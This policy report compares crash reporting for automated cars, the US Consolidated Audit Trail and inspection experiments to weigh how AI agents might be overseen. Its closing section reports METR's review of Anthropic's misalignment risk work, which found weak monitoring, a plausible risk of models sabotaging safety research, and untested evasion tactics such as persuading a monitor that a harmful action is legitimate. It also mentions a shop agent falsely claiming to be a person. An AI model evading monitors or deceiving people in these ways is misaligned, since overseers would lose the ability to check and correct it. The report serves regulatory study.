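In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and can sell new cars without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards. It has to monitor two kinds of automation. Level 2 driver-assistance systems steer and control speed while a person supervises, and Level 3 to 5 automated driving systems can do all the driving, at least in some conditions.

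Until 2021, NHTSA relied on news reports, complaints and voluntary company disclosures to learn that a vehicle's automated system had been on during a crash. On 29 June 2021, it ordered 108 companies, including car makers, software firms and ride services, to report such crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Its acting head, Steven Cliff, said the data would help the agency identify safety problems quickly, according to Land Line's *NHTSA mandates crash reports from automated vehicle companies*.

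The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, companies must report such a crash if, for example, somebody dies or goes to hospital, or if it involves a pedestrian. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out every crash in which the system handed control back to the driver just before the collision. A reporting rule for agents would need a similar window, because an agent may finish its task days before anyone is harmed.

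Mandatory reporting identified many more crashes than NHTSA's own investigations had. In the five years or so to June 2021, NHTSA opened 30 special investigations into Tesla crashes where it suspected that driver assistance was in use. In the first ten and a half months of the reporting order, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. The two counts are not equivalent because NHTSA chose only some crashes to investigate, but it had no national count before the order.

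The reports did not show that Teslas were more dangerous than other cars. Many Teslas send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while some competitors learn of a crash only when a customer complains, so Tesla's closer monitoring gave it more crashes to report. The reports also omit the number of miles driven with each system, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA warns that totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash and describe it differently. Incident reports about AI agents would have all these problems.

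A duty to report also lets a regulator penalize a company that leaves out the most serious part of an incident. In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but omitted the dragging. In 2024, the agency fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting that violated its mandatory reporting order, and Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. The fine depended on someone discovering the omission, and the taxi had recorded video that officials could compare with the report.

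NHTSA has since loosened its reporting rules. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and no longer required reports of some minor ones. The government announced the order with a plan to exempt more driverless vehicles from federal safety standards, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The longer deadline probably does little harm if officials mainly look for patterns, but it leaves them less time to secure evidence after an individual crash. In October 2025 the agency said it would propose making the reporting duty permanent, since the order was due to expire in April 2026. A 2026 NHTSA filing still described the duties under the third amendment.

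NHTSA now has fewer people to read the reports. In February 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk, cut the agency's staff. The office for vehicle automation safety lost three of about seven people, according to news reports at the time. By July the agency as a whole had lost more than a quarter of its workforce, according to Insurance Journal.

Musk also runs Tesla, which had criticised the reporting order and was under investigation by NHTSA. The agency said it would enforce the law on all manufacturers and pointed out that the previous administration had expanded its payroll, according to Fortune (2025). Its investigations of Tesla continued. The cuts reduced NHTSA's capacity, but they were a political decision rather than a failure to find engineers.

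The reporting order has been a good source of information and took few officials to set up. Four people can receive crash reports from more than 100 companies, but they cannot also examine the software behind a suspicious pattern. Staff elsewhere in the agency do investigate defects.

### Five months to explain one afternoon

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered. More than 300 shares and funds lost over 60% of their value, and some that had cost $30 moments earlier sold for a penny, according to the Federal Register (2012). Two agencies had to find out why. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in shares and options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date.

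CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summarised the findings in *Crash Cart*. Investors were already nervous when an institution used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. Traders who profit from price differences then spread the shock to other markets within minutes. Chilton stressed that there was no single culprit.

According to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the agencies published preliminary findings after 12 days, but the full explanation appeared only on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. To check whether buyers had disappeared before prices collapsed, the SEC's economists had to reconstruct the unfilled orders for thousands of stocks. Several exchanges could supply this information. For the others, staff tried to combine records from different exchanges and from the brokers' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory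 Authority (FINRA). They could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events in the right sequence, so their reconstruction remained incomplete.

It was even harder to tell who had placed an order. The exchanges' records generally named the broker but not the customer. To identify customers, officials had to write to each broker and wait days or weeks for complete answers. Examining trades in one share on one day could require hundreds of these requests. The replies gave the date of a trade but usually not the time, and omitted orders that the customer had cancelled. One customer could also appear under different names at different brokers. The SEC concluded that, without a common identifier, regulators could not detect a scheme spread over several brokers, however technically skilled they were.

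The two agencies had the legal power to demand the records, and firms had kept them. More staff could have written the requests and cleaned the data faster, but they could not have matched customers across records that did not identify them consistently. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the futures market, including on the day of the crash.

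### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC had begun planning a common record before the crash, setting up a task force in 2009 (SEC, 2010). It proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. The trail now covers every order in American shares and listed options, from when a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled.

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell 10,000 shares. The broker passes the order to a second broker, which sends 6,000 shares to one exchange and 4,000 to another. Each firm reports its own step to a central database, with an order number and the time. The database links the steps by matching order numbers between firms, and gives the whole chain a single identifier. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) calls this a "daisy chain". The fund also has its own code, which is the same at every broker. An official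 can therefore follow the fund's orders across the market without knowing its name, and ask a broker for the name if necessary.

The SEC originally wanted most of this information in real time or close to it. It expected exchanges to report within a year of a detailed plan taking effect and brokers within two years. The timetable slipped badly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | SEC proposes the trail |
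| July 2012 | SEC adopts the rule, without real-time reporting |
| November 2016 | SEC approves the exchanges' detailed plan |
| 2018–2024 | Exchanges and brokers start reporting in phases |
| July 2024 | Exchanges tell the SEC that the trail is complete |

The decision to make the exchanges and FINRA build the system together caused part of the delay. The SEC has since concluded that ownership by 29 bodies made the trail hard to administer, as National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains. FINRA has long complained about the voting rules, under which four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of 27 votes and could impose costs on the other owners.

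The trail has also cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016, the SEC estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. In *Statement On Consolidated Audit Trail Revised Funding Model*, SEC commissioner Uyeda (2023) warned that the total cost might soon approach $1 billion, and he voted against the funding plan partly for that reason. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, the budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million.

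Most of the overspending reflects the growth of trading. The SEC forecast about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail received 154 trillion in 2024, about ten times as many. Dividing the original 2025 budget by that volume gives a cost of about $1.60 per million records, less than half the $3.80 implied by the SEC's 2016 estimate.

Common records can still be wrong. FINRA fined the trading firm Citadel Securities $1 million for inaccurately reporting certain details of about 42.2 billion events to the Consolidated Audit Trail, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities to Pay $1M Over CAT Reporting Failures* (2024). The errors accumulated over four years, and 42.2 billion is less than 0.02% of the events the trail received in 2022 and 2023 alone. But a small share of errors can matter if they all come from a firm that an official is investigating.

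Privacy has been as contentious as cost. The original design would have given officials at the SEC and every exchange access to customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The database would have included investors whom no one suspected of wrongdoing, and a break-in could have exposed them all. Cook, FINRA's chief executive, argued for removing small investors' personal details in *CAT Should Be Modified to Cease Collecting Personal Information on Retail Investors*, although he also said the trail had improved regulators' tools. Trade groups called the threat to privacy "Orwellian", according to PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups*.

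The SEC gave way in stages. In 2020 it stopped requiring social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the names and addresses of American individuals, and in January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the details they already held. Officials kept the customer code, so they can still follow one person's trading, but they again have to ask brokers for the name. This solves most of the privacy problem but adds some delay. A lawsuit in Texas still challenges the SEC's authority to require the trail at all.

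Regulators have found the trail useful. The SEC cited data from it in the prosecution of an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. A single case does not show how many more manipulators officials now catch. The decision to keep the trail is stronger evidence that it is useful. Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, called for abolishing it, and the SEC's present chairman, Paul Atkins, contributed to that plan. After a review, his agency still concluded that the trail was necessary.

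On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the trail (SEC, 2026). Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as they do now, but to the SEC or a contractor it chooses. Congress would fund the system, and the SEC would recover the money through fees on the exchanges. The proposal is open for public comment until early 2027, so the exchanges still own the system.

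The trail does not cover futures, the market where the 75,000 contracts were sold. If the events of May 2010 happened again, the SEC could reconstruct the fall in share prices much faster, but it would still have to get information about the earlier futures sale from the CFTC.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The table compares the three fields with AI agents in the features that made supervision easier or harder.

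| | Airliners | Driverless cars | Share trading | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated firms | A few large manufacturers | 108 companies in the first order | 29 exchanges and industry bodies, plus brokers | Dozens of model providers, and an unknown number of companies that build or use agents |
| Identifying the actor | Registration number on each aircraft | Licence plate and vehicle number | Customer code, then a request to the broker | Often impossible from outside |
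| Common records | Flight recorders and design files | Standard crash report | Linked record of each order | None |
| Speed of change | About five years to certify the 737 MAX | Software updates between model years | Options quotes grew about 50% a year from 2017 to 2025 | Capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year |

Aviation is the closest match for supervising the largest model providers. These providers are few, each has a lot to lose, and an official can get to know their staff and methods. The FAA's Boeing office had 47 people, not many more than the 38 in the AI Office's safety unit. Both regulators depend on the company's tests and have to notice when a change makes an earlier test irrelevant, as the change to MCAS did.

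Boeing's engineers could work out from the MCAS code what the software would do with a given sensor reading. A duty to disclose that code and the assumptions behind it would have given the FAA most of what it needed. Nobody can read a language model's weights in the same way. Anthropic could not explain why its shop agent claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, so officials would not have learned why even if a law had forced the company to tell them everything it knew.

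Crash reporting would be easier to copy for AI agents, because an authority can demand standard reports from known companies without building a large system of its own. It works for cars because somebody usually notices a collision, police attend, insurers ask questions and the damaged vehicle remains as evidence. A reporting duty for agents would bring in reports of deleted databases and unauthorised purchases, but it would miss much of the discrimination because few victims notice it.

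For the thousands of companies that use agents, the audit trail is the more relevant model. Like the SEC in 2010, officials investigating an agent today have to work with records that several companies keep in different formats, with no common identifier for the actor. A shared identifier and matching numbers at each handover could link a model provider's records to those of a shop or payment service. The audit trail also shows that an authority can follow one actor across many companies without storing anyone's name.

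At the audit trail's rate of $1.60 per million records, storing the 3.65 billion agent logs a year in the earlier example would cost about $6 million if each log contained 1,000 steps. The actual cost would be much higher, because a record of a share order consists of a few standard fields, such as price, quantity and time, while the record of one agent step may include an entire contract or a person's medical history. Removing names from free text would also be far harder than deleting a column of names from a database.

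Standard fields also let the SEC define suspicious behaviour precisely. Software can search for a trader who places large orders, cancels them within moments and profits on the other side of the market. Before software can search for an AI agent that misleads customers, however, someone must work out what misleading behaviour looks like in millions of different conversations.

The pace of AI makes a 14-year project unrealistic. Options quotes rose about 28-fold in the eight years to 2025, which helped push the audit trail far over budget. At the past year's rate, capacity to run AI agents would grow about 28-fold in just over two years. An authority would have to start with a small set of records for the riskiest uses and expect to change their format soon.

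Finally, investors trade shares on an American exchange through a broker, which can lose its licence if it refuses to report. AI agents have no equivalent intermediary. Large model providers could perform a similar role for agents that run on their systems, and payment companies could do so for agents that spend money. Neither would cover an agent that runs on a business's own copy of an open-weight model and buys nothing.

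## Experiments on inspections and auditors in other industries

Researchers cannot tell from the histories of aviation, driverless cars and share trading what more inspectors or better auditors would have achieved. To find out, they need to compare similar companies that receive different amounts of oversight for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Regulators send inspectors to the worst companies, so simple comparisons can misleadingly link inspections with bad behaviour. However, a few authorities have chosen whom to inspect by lottery, and in one case an office move had much the same effect.

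### Safety inspections by lottery

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that they had not. After an inspection, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The study found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness, or were more likely to close. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals, converted from logarithms, of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

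The study's weak point is its comparison group. According to the Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers did not know which other companies had been in the lottery, so they had to pick uninspected companies from the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some say over which of the randomly selected companies they visited, so the comparison group may include selected companies that they skipped. The department rates the evidence of cause and effect as "moderate".

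The same three researchers then studied a federal lottery, this time with data on the workplaces that were not selected as well as those that were. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate and randomly chose which to inspect. The study covered 13,251 of them between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not selected, over the year of the inspection and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the selected workplaces. Among those inspected, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the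 time, so the finding narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates a much larger effect for the same programme: 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. The longer period explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces not selected for inspection within the next three years anyway. This shrinks the measured difference between the two groups, and the lower estimate doesn't correct for it. But the researchers committed in advance to the method behind the lower estimate, so it is harder to dismiss as the result of choosing a method that happened to show an effect. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, which is $4,250 per serious injury avoided on the lower estimate and about $1,400 on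 the higher one, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so it matters which ones they choose. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains why past injuries are a poor guide. A factory with a terrible record may no longer be the most dangerous, and its managers may not change anything after an inspection. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries on the same budget, or as many as 16,000 more over the decade. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. These estimates are calculated from old data, and OSHA would still have to explain to employers why a program had selected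 them.

### More inspections in Gujarat

Extra inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator was already good at choosing whom to visit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which has too few qualified inspectors for the number of polluting plants. According to a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run field experiments, the board raised inspections to the legal minimum at 481 of 960 plants and treated the rest as usual. The first group received more than twice as many inspections as the second, but the board had no say in where the extra ones went.

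Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think the random visits went to the wrong plants, because inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits the board chose. When the board chose, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model of these choices, the researchers estimated that the board's own inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

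The factor of three comes from a simulation and depends on the model, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment. Neither result shows that more inspectors would be useless. The experiment added inspections but did not let the board choose which plants received them, and the board would probably have achieved more with them if it had been able to choose. Each additional visit might still have achieved less than the one before, since the board was already watching the worst plants closely.

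Mild violators also had little to fear from an extra visit. According to its records, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the legal limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. The board was good at choosing which plants to visit, but it had poor information about what they emitted. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

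### Auditors whom the factory no longer paid

The auditors were one source of that poor information. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and sends the board a report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

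*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. At 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors.

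Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

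Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors volunteering for the better-paid work. Six months after the last audit, pollution from the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, a measure that puts different pollutants on one scale. The dirtiest plants, which had most reason to expect a severe penalty, made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Part of the average effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their readings lowers the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers argue that the readings are genuine because these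 plants had long records of violations.

The board had been receiving audit reports for years but considered them too unreliable to act on, so hiring more officials to read them would have achieved nothing. The reform gave the board information it could use and left the checking to the auditors and the colleges. The researchers estimated the additional cost, including new pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these estimates far from definitive.

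The researchers also can't say which part of the package caused the results, since they introduced most of it at once. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. With random assignment but no repeat readings, auditors could have collected the higher fee and still invented numbers. With repeat readings alone, they would still have looked for lenient clients to please. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who checked the auditors might have started colluding with them.

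### Two supervisors for five states

While the Gujarat experiments added oversight to a system that already had some, a group of American lenders lost nearly all of theirs in 1983. The lenders were savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly financed homes. The office that supervised them in Texas and four neighbouring states had been in Little Rock, Arkansas, for half a century when the national authority ordered it to move to Dallas as fast as possible. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Most of those who stayed were clerks and assistants. Only two field supervisors remained to oversee almost 500 lenders, and normal supervision did not return for about two years.

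The official reason for the move was Dallas's better air connections, and Texas had lobbied for it since the 1950s, so it had nothing to do with the condition of the lenders. Kandrac and Schlusche focused on federally chartered lenders, which followed nearly identical rules nationwide. This let them separate the effect of supervision from that of the law.

The lenders with almost no supervisors raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points compared with similar lenders elsewhere. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. More of them failed, and the authorities took longer to close the insolvent ones, which cost taxpayers more. A weak regional economy can't easily explain this, because commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern. The extra risk-taking stopped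 after the authorities brought in emergency staff from other regions. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, 250 of them arrived in 1986 for six weeks of intensive work.

A separate group of federal staff examined the lenders' books, and these examinations also became less frequent after the move. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), therefore treats the episode as a loss of both supervision and examination. This matters little for the general conclusion, but the supervisors' departure may not account for the whole effect.

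The case is unusually relevant to a young technology for two reasons. First, laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just allowed these lenders to make riskier kinds of property investment, which were new to them. Supervisors could question whether a permitted loan was wise, but examiners checking compliance could not. Second, the supervisors were hard to replace. The head of the regional office had warned before the move that their skills were "not routinely available in any job market", and a government-wide drive to cut staff then discouraged recruitment.

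Few authorities lose nearly all their supervisors at once. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) examines a smaller difference in staffing. It uses the fact that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supervises banking groups through 12 districts, and that each district's staff spend more time on its largest banks. The largest bank in one district can therefore get more attention than a bank of the same size in a district with larger banks.

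Hirtle and colleagues compared banks that received more attention from supervisors with banks of similar size, complexity and type of business. The more closely supervised banks had a 15–25% lower share of loans that borrowers were not repaying as agreed. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours was associated with 9–10% lower earnings volatility. The difference in risk was greatest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The closely supervised banks did not grow noticeably more slowly or earn noticeably less.

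The banks' ranks were not assigned at random, so the largest bank in a small district may differ from its match in ways the data don't record, such as how much competition it faces. The researchers also could not observe how good the supervision was or what supervisors did to reduce risk. Federal Reserve economists wrote both banking studies, and the Federal Reserve has an interest in evidence that supervision works. However, other research also suggests that supervision reduces risk. Hirtle and colleagues cite a study by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela in which banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed.

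### Which of these conditions hold for AI agents

We know of no comparable experiment on an AI regulator. Whether the results apply to AI regulation depends on what made oversight work in these industries, starting with the ability to find the companies worth inspecting.

The AI Office can easily look at every one of the largest model providers, since it sent its first requests to a little over 30 companies and has 38 people in its safety unit. In the later years of the savings and loan crisis, the normal limit was three lenders per supervisor. The AI Office is within that limit, unlike the two supervisors left in 1983, although a model is much harder to examine than a loan book.

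National authorities may well be. If German companies used 25,000 high-risk AI systems, the 100 posts in Germany's draft law would leave each official with 250 systems, about the number of lenders each of those two supervisors oversaw. These authorities will also start without the knowledge that made the Gujarat board's choices so effective. OSHA had an injury record for each workplace on its list, but an authority looking for an AI recruitment agent that rejects older applicants will have only a register of names and purposes, and some complaints. Incident counts would be a poor substitute, as Tesla's crash reports showed.

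Random inspections would be inefficient at first, as they were in Gujarat, but the authority would learn from them what violators have in common. OSHA's lottery, for example, gave Johnson and colleagues the data to work out where inspections prevent the most injuries.

An inspector also has to be able to see or measure the problem. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same chimney a few days later and repeat the measurement with the same equipment. Only some questions about AI agents can be answered in a similar way.

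| What the authority wants to know | Can an inspector establish it on a visit? |
|---|---|
| Whether a test environment is cut off from the internet | Yes, by checking every connection |
| Whether a recruitment agent marks down older applicants | Largely, by submitting identical applications with different ages |
| Whether an agent misled a particular customer last spring | Only if somebody has kept the log |
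| Whether rival shops' pricing agents have stopped competing | Not at a single company |

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, and Duflo and colleagues note that a plant could hide its usual pollution by running its filters only when auditors were due. A company can change an agent's instructions or underlying model far more quickly than a factory can clean its smoke, so an announced test of an agent would be of little use unless the authority could confirm that customers were using the same version.

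AI companies most clearly fail to meet the condition that testers be independent of the companies they test. They generally choose their own outside testers, as Anthropic chose METR after its three intrusions. The Gujarat experiment shows how badly a system can fail when the company picks the auditor and nobody repeats the measurements. Being chosen by Anthropic doesn't make METR's work unreliable, and a tester with a reputation to protect has more to lose than a cheap auditor in Gujarat. EU law already permits a better arrangement, in which the AI Office appoints its own experts to evaluate a model.

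Accurate reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the board was known to act on them. In the year before the auditor experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants. The AI Office has no such record yet, so better information about agents may have less effect on companies until they see how the office uses it.

An authority could test these findings itself, though not on the largest providers. OSHA's lottery covered more than 13,000 workplaces and still produced a borderline result, so an experiment on 30 companies would detect only an enormous effect. When the EU's high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, a national authority could randomly select half of the registered AI recruitment agents for inspection. It would then have to test the agents in both halves in the same way, as the researchers in Gujarat measured pollution at all the plants. If it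 compared only recorded violations, the inspected half would look worse because inspections uncover violations that would otherwise go unrecorded.

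## Trials of ways to monitor more with the same staff

An authority that can't recruit more inspectors can try to monitor more with the ones it has, by giving them better software, using the work of outside auditors or making agents easier to trace. It can also charge the industry for its work and pay specialists more, so that government budgets and pay scales no longer limit how many it employs. Regulators and companies have tried parts of all these remedies.

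### Software that sorts what supervisors receive

Financial regulators use supervisory technology mostly to decide what staff should read first. A typical system converts filings or complaints into searchable text and extracts facts such as the firm and the product. A model trained on earlier cases then scores each item for risk. Staff start with the highest-scoring items, and their decisions help train the next version of the model. Other systems monitor markets for unusual trades.

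Suppose 40 older applicants complain about the recruitment agent in the earlier example, each naming a different employer. Officials who read the complaints one at a time might think they were unrelated. Software could show that all 40 employers had bought their agent from the same start-up, but only if the authority knew which agent each employer used.

New tools can save regulators a lot of time. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for the ratings company S&P Global, describe a tool that the Italian market regulator CONSOB built with the University of Trento to find misleading environmental claims in documents about green bonds. It cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes, so one analyst could check 24 times as many documents. A central bank told them that an AI agent had shortened its risk reviews of supervised firms from a week to less than a day. These figures don't show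 how many misleading claims the Italian tool missed, or whether the central bank prevented any losses.

In a 2025 survey of 148 supervisors, only 2% had generative AI in sustained use, while 30% of financial firms said they had fully deployed it. The two groups answered differently worded questions, which probably exaggerates the gap. Including pilots and limited use, 34% of supervisors had started using it, while 73% of firms used it in at least some teams. More than half of the supervisors (54%) said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools. Digital Transformation Solutions, which co-wrote the analysis, runs a technology platform for governments and so has an interest in governments buying more technology, but the supervisors were reporting their own shortcomings.

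The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a strong reason to look for ways to monitor more with the same staff. It is preparing to check about 60,000 more businesses for compliance with money-laundering rules, on top of the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in June that the FCA was exploring agents as a "first responder" to market abuse, working through a billion rows of data a day.

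In July 2026, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) went further by recommending an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which AI tools would look for patterns across firms that no single firm can see. If many customers' agents moved savings at the same moment, for example, each bank would see only its own withdrawals. The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills how AI might change personal finance by 2030, and the model is one of his seven priority recommendations. It could cover authorisation, supervision and enforcement, with some AI agents passing work to others, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. The FCA's leadership has yet to decide whether to adopt it.

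Critics of such tools worry that a regulator will come to depend on suppliers it may have to investigate and on software it cannot check. Mills warns that firms relying on the same few models could all fail in the same way. If the FCA's tools ran on one of those models, they might miss the same errors as the banks' tools.

Supervisors can depend less on suppliers by building their own tools, and Fernández and colleagues find that they increasingly do. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, though many authorities lack the engineers to do this. Officials can check the software without understanding how it works, by reading a random selection of the files it did not flag. If they read 1,000 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of unflagged files contain a problem. Without such a check, they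 would not know whether a month with few flags meant good conduct or software that was missing problems. Even good software can produce more false alarms than a small staff can read.

Sorting software saves staff time, but it can sort only what an authority receives. Banks and exchanges have sent supervisors standardized data for decades. The AI Office gets documents from a few dozen model providers but no routine records of what agents do, so it has nothing comparable to the FCA's billion rows of data a day.

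### Auditors inside the AI companies

An outside auditor can examine material that a company will not publish and then publish its own conclusions, which a regulator can read without having to employ the auditors. The company shares its internal assessment of a risk, and the auditor asks questions and sometimes runs tests. The work is slow. When the research organisation SecureBio reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report, it received 110 pages of additional material and asked the company more than 70 questions over two months.

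The most informative audit so far concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three researchers at the testing organisation METR, broadly agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and judged the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

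春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the reviewers also read passages Anthropic had left out of the public version, which gave examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker, and some kinds of sabotage of safety research more likely, than the public version suggested. They also found that one of Anthropic's tests missed ways a model could evade monitoring, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Later incidents involved such methods. An official who had read only the public report would have been too reassured and might not have known what to ask for.

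Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, an auditor who relies on a company's account of the evidence will struggle to catch a company that lies. METR acknowledged after an earlier review that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

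METR got much more access when it studied Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, but it could publish much less of what it saw. It examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others speed up too.

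METR could still disagree in public. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but a regulator with the power to demand documents could read the full version in confidence.

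Since October, six METR employees have had company equipment, desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic can no longer veto what this team publishes. It can remove information in agreed categories, and decides what falls into them, but METR may say publicly what access it had. 春夏冬 reports that the team does not see customer data, legally privileged information or, normally, the design of the models. Anthropic fears leaks, and METR has had two security incidents this year, though METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. The team can judge how Anthropic trains and guards its models. The exclusion of customer data matters most for monitoring agents in use, because the team cannot look through customers' logs for an agent that is rejecting older applicants.

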